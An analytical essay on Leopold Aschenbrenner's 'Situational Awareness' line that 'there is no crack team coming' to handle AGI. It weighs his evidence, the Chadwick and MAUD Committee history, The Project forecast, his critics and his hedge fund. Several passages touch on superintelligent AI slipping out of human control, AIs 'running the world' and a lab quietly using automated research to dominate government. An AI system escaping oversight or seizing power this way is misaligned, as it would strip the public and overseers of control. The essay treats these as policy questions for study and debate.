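# Aschenbrenner's claim that "there is no crack team coming" to handle AGI

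## What did Aschenbrenner say, and where did the idea come from?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young German researcher who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, including AI research. Near the end he wrote that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". He thought that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was about to happen, and that the fate of the world rested on them for the next few years.

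Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated top of his class at nineteen, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He later received a formal warning for sending board members a memo that called OpenAI's defences against foreign theft inadequate. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and told its staff that he had leaked information. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on the same day as the essays, he said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers. He said the only confidential matter the company could point to was a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He also says the company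 told him that the earlier warning was why it fired him instead of reprimanding him again. OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason. It did not reply when Transformer sought comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Aschenbrenner had therefore already tried to alert the people in charge of a leading AI company before he published the essays. He told Patel that they called security their first priority but would not make the trade-offs it required.

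The last chapter depends on the argument of the earlier ones, in which Aschenbrenner extends three trends. The computing power behind the largest models roughly triples each year, and algorithms improve at about the same pace, so effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. The third trend is "unhobbling", his word for the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work by itself. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler, and argues that a second jump of that size would bring AGI by about 2027. Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then do AI research, compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work.

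He thought the AI companies were not ready for this because their security was too weak to keep secrets from China, and nobody had solved alignment (making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend) for systems smarter than their supervisors. He believed no startup could handle superintelligence, so he predicted that the US government would start its own AGI programme, which he called The Project, in 2027 or 2028. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), described his work as a speculative but useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. The "we" in it probably refers to the people in those conversations.

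### "Parting Thoughts"

The last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, is short and adds no new evidence. It opens with a quotation from the British physicist James Chadwick, who recalls realising in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. Chadwick had "nobody to talk to about it", lay awake, and began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later. Aschenbrenner plainly sees his own circle in that position, although his caption also credits Chadwick's report with spurring the Manhattan Project into action.

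He then contrasts his view with those of two camps. He credits the "doomers", who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, with having taken AGI seriously for many years. But he thinks their ideas no longer match how deep learning works in practice, that an indefinite pause is unworkable, and that they ignore the threat from authoritarian states. He agrees with the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, that progress must continue, but dismisses most of the rest of what they say as posturing by people who want to build small products on top of other firms' models. He argues that they deny AGI itself when they deny its risks, because a technology too weak to be dangerous is only a better chatbot.

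Aschenbrenner's alternative is "AGI realism". He says the smartest people in the field have converged on it, but he doesn't name them. On this view, superintelligence is a matter of national security because it will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built. He argues that America must lead, so it can't pause, and it must build power plants and computing clusters on American soil and make the labs far more secure. He thinks the risks from war and from systems nobody can fully control are real, but that people can manage them if they stop improvising. For this he asks for "good people" with a seriousness he had not yet seen from anyone.

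Under the heading "What if we're right?" Aschenbrenner asks the reader to suppose that the AI people of San Francisco are not crazy. They invented and built the technology, and they expect AGI within the decade. He grants that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong, but offers it as the single most likely scenario. AGI no longer feels abstract to him. He can picture the cluster that will train it, the rough mix of algorithms, and "the list of people that will matter".

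Aschenbrenner begins the crack team passage with a child's picture of the world, in which heroic scientists, supremely competent military men and calm leaders step in when things get serious. "It is not so", he writes. He says that behind the facade there are usually just a few "live players", desperately trying to keep things from falling apart. He estimates that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" realise what is about to happen and "have situational awareness". By this he means a person's grasp of how soon the change from AGI will come and how large it will be, though AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. He adds that he probably knows, or is one step removed from, everyone who could plausibly run The Project.

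Aschenbrenner's intended audience shifts oddly at this point. In the introduction he addresses outsiders and offers to tell them "what we see". Now he tells the reader that the people holding things together "are you and your buddies and their buddies", which is true only if the reader is already an insider.

### Three claims and a time limit

The passage runs several assertions together. They need separate names, because evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched:

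- The absence claim: no crack team exists or is on its way.
- The numbers claim: only a few hundred people understand what is coming.
- The responsibility claim: the outcome therefore rests on those people, who have a duty to act.

Aschenbrenner never defines a crack team, but his childhood heroes suggest what one would need. The scientists understand the problem, the military men are competent, and the leaders have the authority to decide. In the rest of this report, "crack team" means a group that understands the AGI transition, is competent to manage it and has the authority to do so. A group that lacks any of the three would not qualify, whether it is a team of brilliant researchers without authority or a government office with full authority but little understanding of the transition.

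Aschenbrenner says flatly that no crack team is coming. He qualifies his estimate of how many people understand the situation with "perhaps", and he cites no survey and gives no test for who counts. He repeats the figure in the introduction, where he places most of these people in San Francisco and the AI labs. He trusts them because they followed the trendlines when others called them crazy, and so predicted the advances of the past few years. He writes that whether they are also right about the next few years "remains to be seen".

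The responsibility claim is partly a reconstruction. Aschenbrenner writes that "the fate of the world rests on these people", but the idea of duty comes from earlier in the chapter, where he hopes that some people will grasp how serious the moment is and hear in it "a solemn call to duty". He also told Patel that he felt such a duty himself, both to make the transition go well and to the national security of the United States. The "therefore" is inferred from how the sentences follow one another.

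He also writes that the world depends on these people "at least for the next few years of midgame", and that someday the matter "will be out of our hands". He does not say who or what will take over, but it could be the US government or the AIs themselves. In his summary of the chapter on The Project, he writes that the "endgame" will take place in a SCIF, a secure facility for classified work. If he is using the chess terms consistently, the midgame ends when The Project begins, in 2027 or 2028. That forecast seems to conflict with his statement that no team is coming. The case for the AIs is that he closes by predicting that "soon, the AIs will be running the world" and calls the few hundred people's role a "final stewardship". If he means the government, his claim holds for three or four years from June 2024. If he means the AIs, it may not hold much longer than that. *Aschenbrenner investor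 letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028" in a letter to investors in his AI fund, which lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026.

### The 2023 version

Aschenbrenner had made a narrower form of the argument fifteen months earlier, in a March 2023 post on his blog, For Our Posterity, titled *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He wrote that "There's no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day".

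Aschenbrenner gave figures for the number of people working on alignment research. He cited another writer's estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, which he found plausible "if we're counting generously", and compared it with his own guess of 100,000 or more researchers in machine learning as a whole, a ratio of about 300 to 1. He supported his guess by noting that one machine learning conference had drawn 30,000 people in 2021. He counted about 7 people at OpenAI, out of roughly 400 staff (just under 2%), working on scalable alignment, the problem of aligning systems too capable for humans to supervise. He guessed that DeepMind had 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000, and that Anthropic, which he thought was doing best, had 20 to 30 out of somewhat over 100, including people who study the inner workings of models. By his figures, the three companies together had fewer than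 60 people on the problem.

The state of the research alarmed Aschenbrenner more than the headcount, and he wrote that looking at it made the shortage vivid to him. Companies were aligning their chatbots by training them on human ratings of their answers, which worked well enough while people could tell a good answer from a bad one. He gave the example of a future GPT-7 that helps run a business and proposes a plan too complicated for its owner to follow. The owner cannot tell whether the plan breaks the law, so a human rating of it is of little use. The labs' best answer was to have AI systems help people supervise other AI systems and to fix problems as they came up, which he thought might work but was too close to improvisation to be Plan A. Much of the other work seemed to him to be theory with little connection to real models, or too slow if AGI was near.

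Still, the 2023 essay is hopeful. Aschenbrenner considered alignment solvable, put the risk of an extinction-level AI catastrophe at about 5% over twenty years, and expected society to wake up to the danger as it had to covid, when America went from indifference to lockdown within weeks. He wanted more and better researchers, with billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried covid vaccines into use.

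A few months later he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, the nearest thing to a crack team. He described it to Patel as an attempt at "an Operation Warp Speed for solving alignment". OpenAI had publicly committed 20% of its computing power to the effort but, by his account, did not keep the commitment. By the time the interview appeared, the team's two leaders had left and it had dissolved. Aschenbrenner does not present the crack team passage as a lesson from this, but the experience is unlikely to have made him more confident that someone else would take charge.

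The passage reads like a rewrite of the earlier essay. "This is it", from 2023, becomes "That's it. That's all there is", and both mention the live players. The figures are also similar, about 300 and "a few hundred", but they count different people. In 2023 Aschenbrenner counted people by their job, and anyone could check his numbers against staff lists. In 2024 he counted people by what they understood about the whole situation, from the pace of progress to the rivalry with China. That group includes many who build AI systems and do no alignment work, and it could well leave out some of the 300, whose research he had called beside the point. The remedy changed as well. The shortage of researchers in 2023 called for recruitment, but by June 2024 he was writing about the fate of the world, and he closed by hoping that the people already there would act with honour.

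Aschenbrenner thanks several people for discussion and comments on the 2023 essay but credits nobody with the SEAL team line, and neither essay cites an earlier argument that there are no adults in the room. The one term he may have borrowed is "live player". The podcast Live Players (2023) and Mollman's *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Peter Thiel each tick differently* (2023) both attribute it to the writer Samo Burja, one of the podcast's hosts. A draft of Burja's *Great Founder Theory* (2018), which predates both of Aschenbrenner's essays, has a chapter on "Live versus Dead Players". Aschenbrenner doesn't mention Burja in either essay, so he may have picked the phrase up in conversation.

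Burja defines a live player as a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things they have not done before, whereas a dead player works from a script. Aschenbrenner moves from live players in one paragraph to people with situational awareness in the next as though they were the same people, although situational awareness concerns what people understand rather than what they can do. His remarks to Patel suggest that many people with situational awareness were not live players. He said that almost all of those who saw AGI coming were "constrained in various ways", by a job at a lab or some other position in which they could not really talk about it.

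## Does it follow that a few hundred insiders are responsible?

The passage's only evidence that no crack team is coming is that Aschenbrenner thinks he knows everyone who might run The Project, either directly or through one other person. If a crack team were forming, he would presumably have heard. But he drew up the list of possible leaders himself, and it can't include anyone he has never heard of. A connection through one other person is also loose. Someone who knows 300 people, each of whom knows 300 others, is connected in this way to as many as 90,000, which is not far short of Aschenbrenner's 2023 guess for the number of machine learning researchers in the world.

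His testimony is stronger evidence about places where he has worked. He told Patel that he used to think capable people in government and the AI labs were handling the important things, but that personal experience and the response to covid changed his mind. Before OpenAI, he belonged to a four-person team at the Future Fund, a foundation that planned to give away billions of dollars from the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It collapsed in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's fraud came out. Seeing that collapse, and then the end of the Superalignment team, gave him good reason to suspect that other institutions were also weaker than they looked.

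Neither of them was a government, though. The interview contains little about Washington beyond an anecdote from Patel. He had asked people working on AI policy there how likely the state was to nationalise the labs, and they told him about procedural obstacles. When he brought up superintelligence, they guessed that the state would nationalise that. They don't seem to have thought much about it before.

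Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it looks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, pointed out in Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies relying on them. Some of the few hundred joined the labs because they already expected AGI, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as several hundred independent judgements. Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought the possibility of AGI deserved serious planning, even if it turns out to be much further off than the companies say.

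### Chadwick's committee

Knowing people in a field is a particularly poor way to learn about secret work. In a footnote to *IV. The Project*, the chapter on the government programme, Aschenbrenner remarks that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. A more awkward case for him is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who did bomb research in England under James Chadwick, whose sleepless nights open Aschenbrenner's last chapter. Chadwick sat on the MAUD Committee, the British government's secret inquiry into whether a bomb was possible, but according to the Nuclear Museum, nobody told Rotblat that the committee existed, because he was not a British citizen.

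There is no evidence that a secret AGI team existed in 2024. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing clusters and well-known researchers, and people would notice if many of either disappeared. A small group making plans inside a defence ministry would be much easier to miss.

In the quotation, Chadwick remembered having nobody to talk to in the spring of 1941, but the Nuclear Museum lists him as a member of the committee, which concluded that a bomb was possible and even inevitable. Wikipedia's *James Chadwick* (2014) adds that he wrote the final draft of the committee's report that year, and that the report led the US government to begin serious research. Aschenbrenner's caption is therefore about right on the history. Others at Liverpool also knew. In an interview held by the broadcaster WGBH, a physicist describes running experiments there with his own team to test whether a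 bomb was feasible, and says that Frisch, another physicist, later joined them.

Chadwick may well have felt alone even while sitting on a committee, since secrecy would have kept him from talking to almost anyone outside the work. He was also speaking long afterwards. The 28 years of sleeping pills date the remark to about 1969, when Charles Weiner recorded his *Interview of James Chadwick* (1969), and the archive that keeps the transcript warns that memories change with time.

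So the man Aschenbrenner chose to illustrate how lonely foresight is belonged to the MAUD Committee, which was close to a crack team. The committee understood the problem and was competent to judge it. It had no authority to build a bomb, but it reported to a government that did. The example doesn't support Aschenbrenner's "That's all there is", but it does support him on a narrower point, that a few people saw the bomb coming early and what they did about it mattered.

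It also casts doubt on his list of possible leaders. Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, was an army engineer who had been overseeing the construction of the Pentagon. Probably few of the physicists who were worrying about uranium in the spring of 1941 had heard of him.

### A team that arrives late

Aschenbrenner's claim that no crack team is coming also seems to conflict with his own forecast of The Project, in which the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the US government is "at the helm".

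The two statements fit together if he means that nobody is ready now and that the state will arrive late and badly prepared. Much of the chapter supports this reading. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he thinks it was with the bomb. By his account, a US uranium committee formed after Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the committee later ignored the British report for months. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government AGI project would be competent either; he just thinks startups would do worse. When Patel asked why the country shouldn't wait for more evidence before taking an irreversible step, he replied that he didn't expect nationalisation tomorrow. If anything,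 he expected it to be like covid, "where it's kind of too late".

The Project would have the authority that the few hundred insiders lack, but it would have to rely on them for much of its understanding. Aschenbrenner imagines "a few hundred researchers" moving to a secure site, and he expects them to include "the same weirdly-small circle" that already spends its weekends talking about AGI. So many of the people now waiting for a team would be on it. Before the Project starts, they can improve security, brief officials and work out a chain of command. Aschenbrenner thought almost nobody was working on the chain of command, and told Patel that "nobody has a plan for the grand project".

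Read this way, "no crack team coming" overstates a more defensible claim, that no crack team will be ready in time unless people start preparing one. Events can also more easily make the weaker claim out of date. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) came from a 12-month study of how to set up and secure such a programme, so the work began around the time Aschenbrenner published. It also describes the idea as widely discussed in Silicon Valley for years, whereas Aschenbrenner was struck by how much the idea surprised his friends.

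Aschenbrenner does not always make clear whether he is forecasting The Project or asking for it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach takes him to be calling for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, and contrasts this with his professed belief in the private sector. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, and says that contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing might be enough. But he also calls The Project the only sane option. If it is inevitable, as he says, the insiders can decide only how early it starts and how well it works.

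Much of this rests on covid, from which Aschenbrenner has drawn two different lessons. In late February 2020 he despaired that so few people took the virus seriously, so he bought masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. That sudden turn made him hopeful in his 2023 essay on For Our Posterity, and in a companion post he predicted that the response to AGI would probably be a "dumpster-fire" but also quite intense. By 2024 covid had become one of his reasons for thinking that nobody was handling AGI.

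Both lessons can be true, because a society can react forcefully but with little skill. Patel went further in the interview. He thought the only part of the American response that worked was Operation Warp Speed, which he regarded as a private effort with government permission. Aschenbrenner pointed to the government's large advance commitments to buy vaccines, and said The Project would look much the same. If so, his best precedent for a crack team is Operation Warp Speed, which did not exist when he was buying masks and came together within months.

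Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that even a late rescue will come. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's forecast of how fast the technology will move. But he has learned to distrust the thought that "they" would never allow something to happen. "There is not always a 'they,'" he writes, and when there is, they can fail to notice a problem until it is too late to solve. As he remembers covid, the government acted well after it was too late, and only once people had begun cancelling events themselves. With a similar delay on AGI, officials could recognize the problem only when they were no longer in charge. He also thinks recognition comes in degrees, since America already knew the stakes before Pearl Harbor but behaved very differently afterward.

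He adds that a lab that had automated its research might keep quiet about it, a possibility Aschenbrenner mostly passes over. Its leaders would have to consider whether they wanted the government to take over the lab or the lab to take over the government.

Aschenbrenner's claim that no crack team is coming and his forecast of The Project can't both be fully right. If the state takes over on his schedule, somebody is coming, however clumsily. If Mowshowitz is right that the state may not take over, the claim could be literally true, but the forecast in the previous chapter is wrong. The few hundred insiders would then matter more, because nobody would relieve them, and be more worrying, because some of them would be running the lab that kept quiet.

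### Who counts as awake?

The numbers claim arguably treats disagreement as ignorance. Aschenbrenner writes that the world will "wake up", which seems to imply that anyone who studies the evidence and still doesn't expect AGI by 2027 hasn't understood it. That would exclude critics from the count of people who understand, however much they know. Thousands of people work on AI in universities and companies around the world, and it would be odd if only a few hundred of them had noticed where it might lead. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, likens this sort of talk to religion, with a "faithful few" who welcome the machine and everyone else left behind. He adds that AI firms and defence contractors have good commercial reasons to exaggerate.

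The best reply is that working on AI is different from thinking through what happens if it succeeds. A specialist can spend years improving image recognition without considering who would control a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner trusted his circle for its forecasting record, and events since he wrote have supported its forecasts more than those of many of its critics. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, on a definition that requires one system to exceed people in every area. That estimate was bold in November 2025, and another year of rapid progress has made it harder to defend.

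Even a good forecasting record doesn't show that only a few hundred people understand the situation. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but has thought carefully about what a government should do if it comes sooner, also understands what matters for handling it. A fair count would include such people and would probably be well above a few hundred.

### Influence, duty and authority

Even if the figure were right, "few understand" would not by itself establish that "the fate of the world rests on these people". That phrase can mean that they have influence, a duty, or the authority to decide, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

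Some of them clearly had influence. Aschenbrenner told Patel that people at the labs had "enormous power" during the next couple of years, and that it was "depreciating". He expected AI to automate their jobs, leaving a few people at the top, along with politicians and generals, in control. But their influence was always limited. By his own account, Congress has to provide the trillions of dollars, and China's leaders will make choices that nobody in San Francisco controls. The outcome also depends on powerful people who have no situational awareness, which is one reason he wants somebody to brief them.

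Duty is easier to argue for. A person who sees a serious danger that others have missed, and can do something about it without unreasonable sacrifice, ought to act. What he ought to do depends on how sure he is. A little confidence is enough to justify warning people or improving a lab's security, but an irreversible step requires much more. People who don't share Aschenbrenner's timetable can also have a duty. For example, an official who has never thought about AGI may have a duty to learn about it.

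Having influence or a duty does not give someone the authority to decide. Manhattan Project scientists recognised this in the Franck Report of 1945, which Grimm Gallery excerpts. They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not, and they felt it their duty to speak up. But they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, and two months later the government bombed Hiroshima. One can think the government decided wrongly and still accept that the physicists had no right to make the decision themselves.

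Aschenbrenner mostly agrees about authority. His case for The Project is largely that company chiefs and nonprofit boards shouldn't command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He told Patel that lab employees could do with some "organs of representative democracy", having seen how they used their power in the dispute over OpenAI's board in November 2023. The last chapter is less precise, because "stewardship" suggests looking after something for its owners, but he never says how the owners might give instructions.

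In New York magazine in April 2025, John Herrman asked whether the public gets a say in any of this, which is a fair question to put to Aschenbrenner. His best answer is that the public would have a say through existing institutions. He wants Congress involved, suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials, and expects the courts to keep their role. That would give the public more say than it had over the Manhattan Project or has over a private lab.

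There are two gaps in this answer. The safeguards come with The Project, which he expects to start late, so they offer little protection during the years when he says the few hundred insiders matter most. He also calls superintelligence and The Project inevitable, which leaves voters to decide only how they happen. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that talk of AGI gives the subject a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The first criticism applies to Aschenbrenner, but the second doesn't, because he wants the government to do a great deal.

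### If there is more time

Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, accepts that the world was not prepared for AGI but disputes how soon it needed to be. He notes that even with a ten-year delay, AGI would arrive far earlier than surveyed AI researchers expected, since they gave a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by 2060. But he argues that a decade would allow time to develop new safety methods and build trust between countries. Drastic measures such as nationalising the labs or shutting out foreign researchers would then be unnecessary, and might stifle the work that solves the problem. He also mentions that Aschenbrenner was raising money for a fund based on the short timeline.

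Kannegieter's extra decade looks much less likely than it did, because his technical evidence is outdated. He argued in August 2024 that language models could not reason, citing a top score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%, and GPT-4's failure at arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

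His argument that the right remedy depends on how much time there is holds up better, and Aschenbrenner partly concedes it. In *IV. The Project* he allows that ordinary regulation "may be appropriate" if AI develops more slowly. The claim about responsibility also depends on the timetable. If AGI is three years away, most of the people available to handle it will be those who already understand it. Over ten years, others can learn, including officials with authority and students who have not yet chosen a subject. Even rapid progress leads some people to learn, because more capable models are harder to overlook.

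## What was the claim used to urge, and how did readers respond?

The last chapter of Situational Awareness is a call to duty, but Aschenbrenner is vague about what any one reader should do. The tenets of AGI realism mostly concern what the country and its labs should do. He wants seriousness and honour from the insiders, whom he calls "you and your buddies", but he doesn't say whether a researcher at a lab should stay or resign, or whom to warn. Elsewhere in the essays he signs off with "see you in the desert", an allusion to Los Alamos that suggests he expects his friends to join The Project when it starts.

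A reader can accept that no crack team is coming and still reject AGI realism. Aschenbrenner himself used much the same premise in a 2023 essay to call for more alignment researchers. Someone else might conclude that the labs should stop until a competent team exists. His argument for a national programme to build superintelligence first needs other premises, chiefly that a rival will build it if America pauses and that researchers can learn to control it in time.

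The claim that no crack team is coming may even count against Aschenbrenner's own programme. If nobody competent is in charge, there is reason to avoid plans that only a very competent team could carry out.

### Readers who wanted a halt

Some of the people most worried about human extinction argued along these lines soon after the essays appeared. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence was perhaps 5 to 15 years away, that the developers were not serious about the main dangers, and that the labs should guard their methods much more closely. But they did not believe anyone would know how to control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner concedes that "muddling through" on alignment is "in some sense a terrible plan", and says it may be the only one available.

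Aschenbrenner's critics argued that his plan needs scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has moved more slowly than forecasters expected. It then needs a large bureaucracy to apply them correctly, although many of its staff will misunderstand the technology. The critics thought the plan could fail even if officials did everything he asked. If superintelligence takes less computing power than he expects, the United States could not monopolise it and would lose the lead that he wants to use for safety work.

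They wanted the US government to lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people until the science is in a very different state. As a first step, governments would confine frontier development to a few computing clusters and monitor them all under the same rules, with no exemption for any government. Other users might still rent chips there. This step would give governments a way to halt AI development if they later decided to, but would not halt it by itself.

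A ban is attractive because it requires less of officials. Governments ban things all the time and often copy one another's laws, but none has ever had to align a superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty would be unstable. Two governments that took AI seriously enough to sign would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, and either could quickly break out of the treaty. His critics answer that this assumes the winner can control what it builds. If both governments believed that nobody could, neither would have much to gain by cheating. This reply works, but it makes the ban depend on persuading Washington and Beijing that nobody could control the technology, which many AI researchers doubt. A ban also takes more skill than its supporters acknowledge, because better algorithms would let a cheat use a smaller cluster, making the inspectors'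 job harder every year. The same uncertainty about computing power threatens Aschenbrenner's monopoly.

Much of this disagreement is about probability. At Aschenbrenner's 2023 estimate of a 5% risk of extinction-level catastrophe, a long and probably unsuccessful campaign for a ban looks like a waste of effort that could have made labs and governments more careful. Someone who puts the risk at 90% will think the campaign is worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. Both sides believe that no crack team is coming, so that claim can't settle the disagreement.

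### Forecast or self-fulfilling prophecy?

Other critics accepted that a small circle of experts has unusual influence, but thought Aschenbrenner was using his badly. Their argument comes from securitisation theory in international relations. An issue becomes "securitised" when someone with enough authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that ordinary politics would rule out, as many did with the covid lockdowns.

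On this theory, the size of a danger does not decide which issues get such treatment. Suppose smoke from a country's power station kills ten people a year across the border. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the station. If the first country fired a missile that killed five, bombing the launch site would seem a normal response.

The response to a threat also depends on who people think is in danger. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten threats to humanity as a whole, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that the great powers failed to deal with such threats when each put its own national security ahead of everyone's survival. The early attempt to put atomic energy under international control failed for this reason, while the response to the ozone hole was more successful.

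Aschenbrenner's critics say he takes a firmly national view of AGI. They count 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". He writes that the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before it sets off an explosion of progress. The critics point out that he fears an adversary stealing the technology more than he fears the rapid progress itself.

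They also think he is helping to cause what he predicts. Congress is unlikely to spend trillions of dollars on The Project unless it sees AI as a matter of national survival, and he is trying to persuade Washington that it is. Officials might then find it difficult to slow down later, even with a comfortable lead, because they can believe they are in a race when they aren't. American officials made that mistake about Soviet missiles during the Cold War.

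Some readers who agreed with many of the forecasts still objected to the essays' talk of a small elite, an "inevitable" outcome and fortunes for those who believed early. It seemed to them like an attempt to make a story come true by telling it. Others replied that these were mostly empirical claims, that critics should explain why any false ones were wrong, and that there was nothing wrong with making true ones.

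The reply is right about chips and algorithms, whose progress doesn't depend on an essayist's forecast. It is weaker for The Project, because what a government does depends partly on what its officials read, so a forecast that the state will take over AGI may help make that happen. But this effect is not necessarily harmful. If China really is close behind and would misuse a lead, officials ought to know. The critics still have to show that Aschenbrenner is wrong about China, or that cooperation was achievable, and their evidence on cooperation comes mostly from other technologies.

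These critics take the responsibility claim at least as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. He compares his circle to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. The critics answer that Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried and failed to restrain the weapons they had helped create. If the comparison is right, the way the insiders describe the problem to officials may be their most important use of influence while they still have it.

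### A warning for generals

One of the warmest responses came from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew Aschenbrenner at OpenAI. In a blog post, he called the essays "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" and complained that people still treated AI as a business story, like personal computing or the internet. He told Fortune (2025) that his first reaction had been "Oh man, another one", but that as he read, he came to think some general or national security official would read the essays and say, "This requires action."

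Aaronson therefore valued the essays as a warning to people who have authority but do not yet understand the situation, almost the reverse of "you and your buddies". He also remembered Aschenbrenner as someone who acted on his own advice. At OpenAI, Aaronson had proposed watermarking ChatGPT's output so that others could identify AI-written text, but nobody was moving the proposal forward. Aschenbrenner immediately said he would take responsibility for pushing it.

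By 2025, people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs had gained influence in Washington, and Aaronson worried that even if Aschenbrenner did not share their view, his essay "will be used by people who do". Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials had eagerly passed it around. That gives the securitisation critics some support, although it doesn't show that the essay changed any decisions.

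The "crack team" line seems to have drawn attention only briefly. In June 2024 Axios made it the last of ten takeaways. Axios quoted the claim that no such team is coming and the estimate of a few hundred people, but left out the sentence saying that the fate of the world rests on them. The headline of Tech Newsday's *No “crack team” coming to save us from AI mistakes* (2024) narrowed the line further, to a warning about errors by AI, and credited it to a "former OpenAI exec", although Aschenbrenner had been a researcher.

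Later writers appear to have made little use of the "no crack team" line in career advice or policy writing. Even a 2026 Free Press article on who should control the most dangerous AI, where the line would have fitted well, opens with Aschenbrenner's forecasts instead. The phrase "situational awareness" lasted better. The New Atlantis borrowed it for a title, and Aschenbrenner named his fund after it.

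### The fund

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, at the same time as the essays. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. In the last chapter of the essays, just before the crack team passage, he writes that "going all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023 has been great", meaning his amplified bet on the chipmaker's shares, but that "the burdens of history are heavy". He told Patel that capital would "really matter" in the decade after AGI, and that if the market priced in AGI tomorrow, an investor could "maybe make 100x".

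Aschenbrenner's former colleagues disagreed about his motives. One former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some of those most worried about extinction "basically think he sold out". Another former colleague thought that he had either stopped believing in the danger or was "arguably being disingenuous". Others accepted his arguments but disapproved of stoking a race with China, or of using AGI to raise money "even if the hype is justified". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, where Aschenbrenner had been active, added that a fund of that size was supplying meaningful amounts of capital to the industry.

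Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change". According to Douglas, Aschenbrenner was becoming a credible voice in finance by betting on his own forecast. A spokesperson said almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund.

That is good evidence that he believed the forecast. It is weaker evidence that he acted from duty, since a person who expected AGI soon and cared only about money would also have bought the shares. The theory of change works only if he uses his credibility for something besides investing. He did gain credibility with investors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, a major technology fund reportedly held back from selling after an analyst there said, "Leopold says it's fine." Fortune also reports that he was meeting chief executives and policymakers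 in private. It is harder to tell whether he changed their minds about security or alignment.

Aschenbrenner's fund did very well for two years, with more than $1.5 billion in October 2025 and about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported for CNBC that it then fell to around $10 billion within weeks. Aschenbrenner had borrowed money to buy shares in chipmakers and data centre companies, and had bet against software firms. When the chip and data centre shares fell and the software shares rose, his lenders demanded more cash, and he had to sell his leveraged positions to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that he was back in the market in August with a $400 million bet.

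Investors' returns depended on when they joined. The fund rose 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, so $100 invested in January had become about $539 by the end of June and about $189 by the end of September. Someone who put in $100 at the start of July had $35 left.

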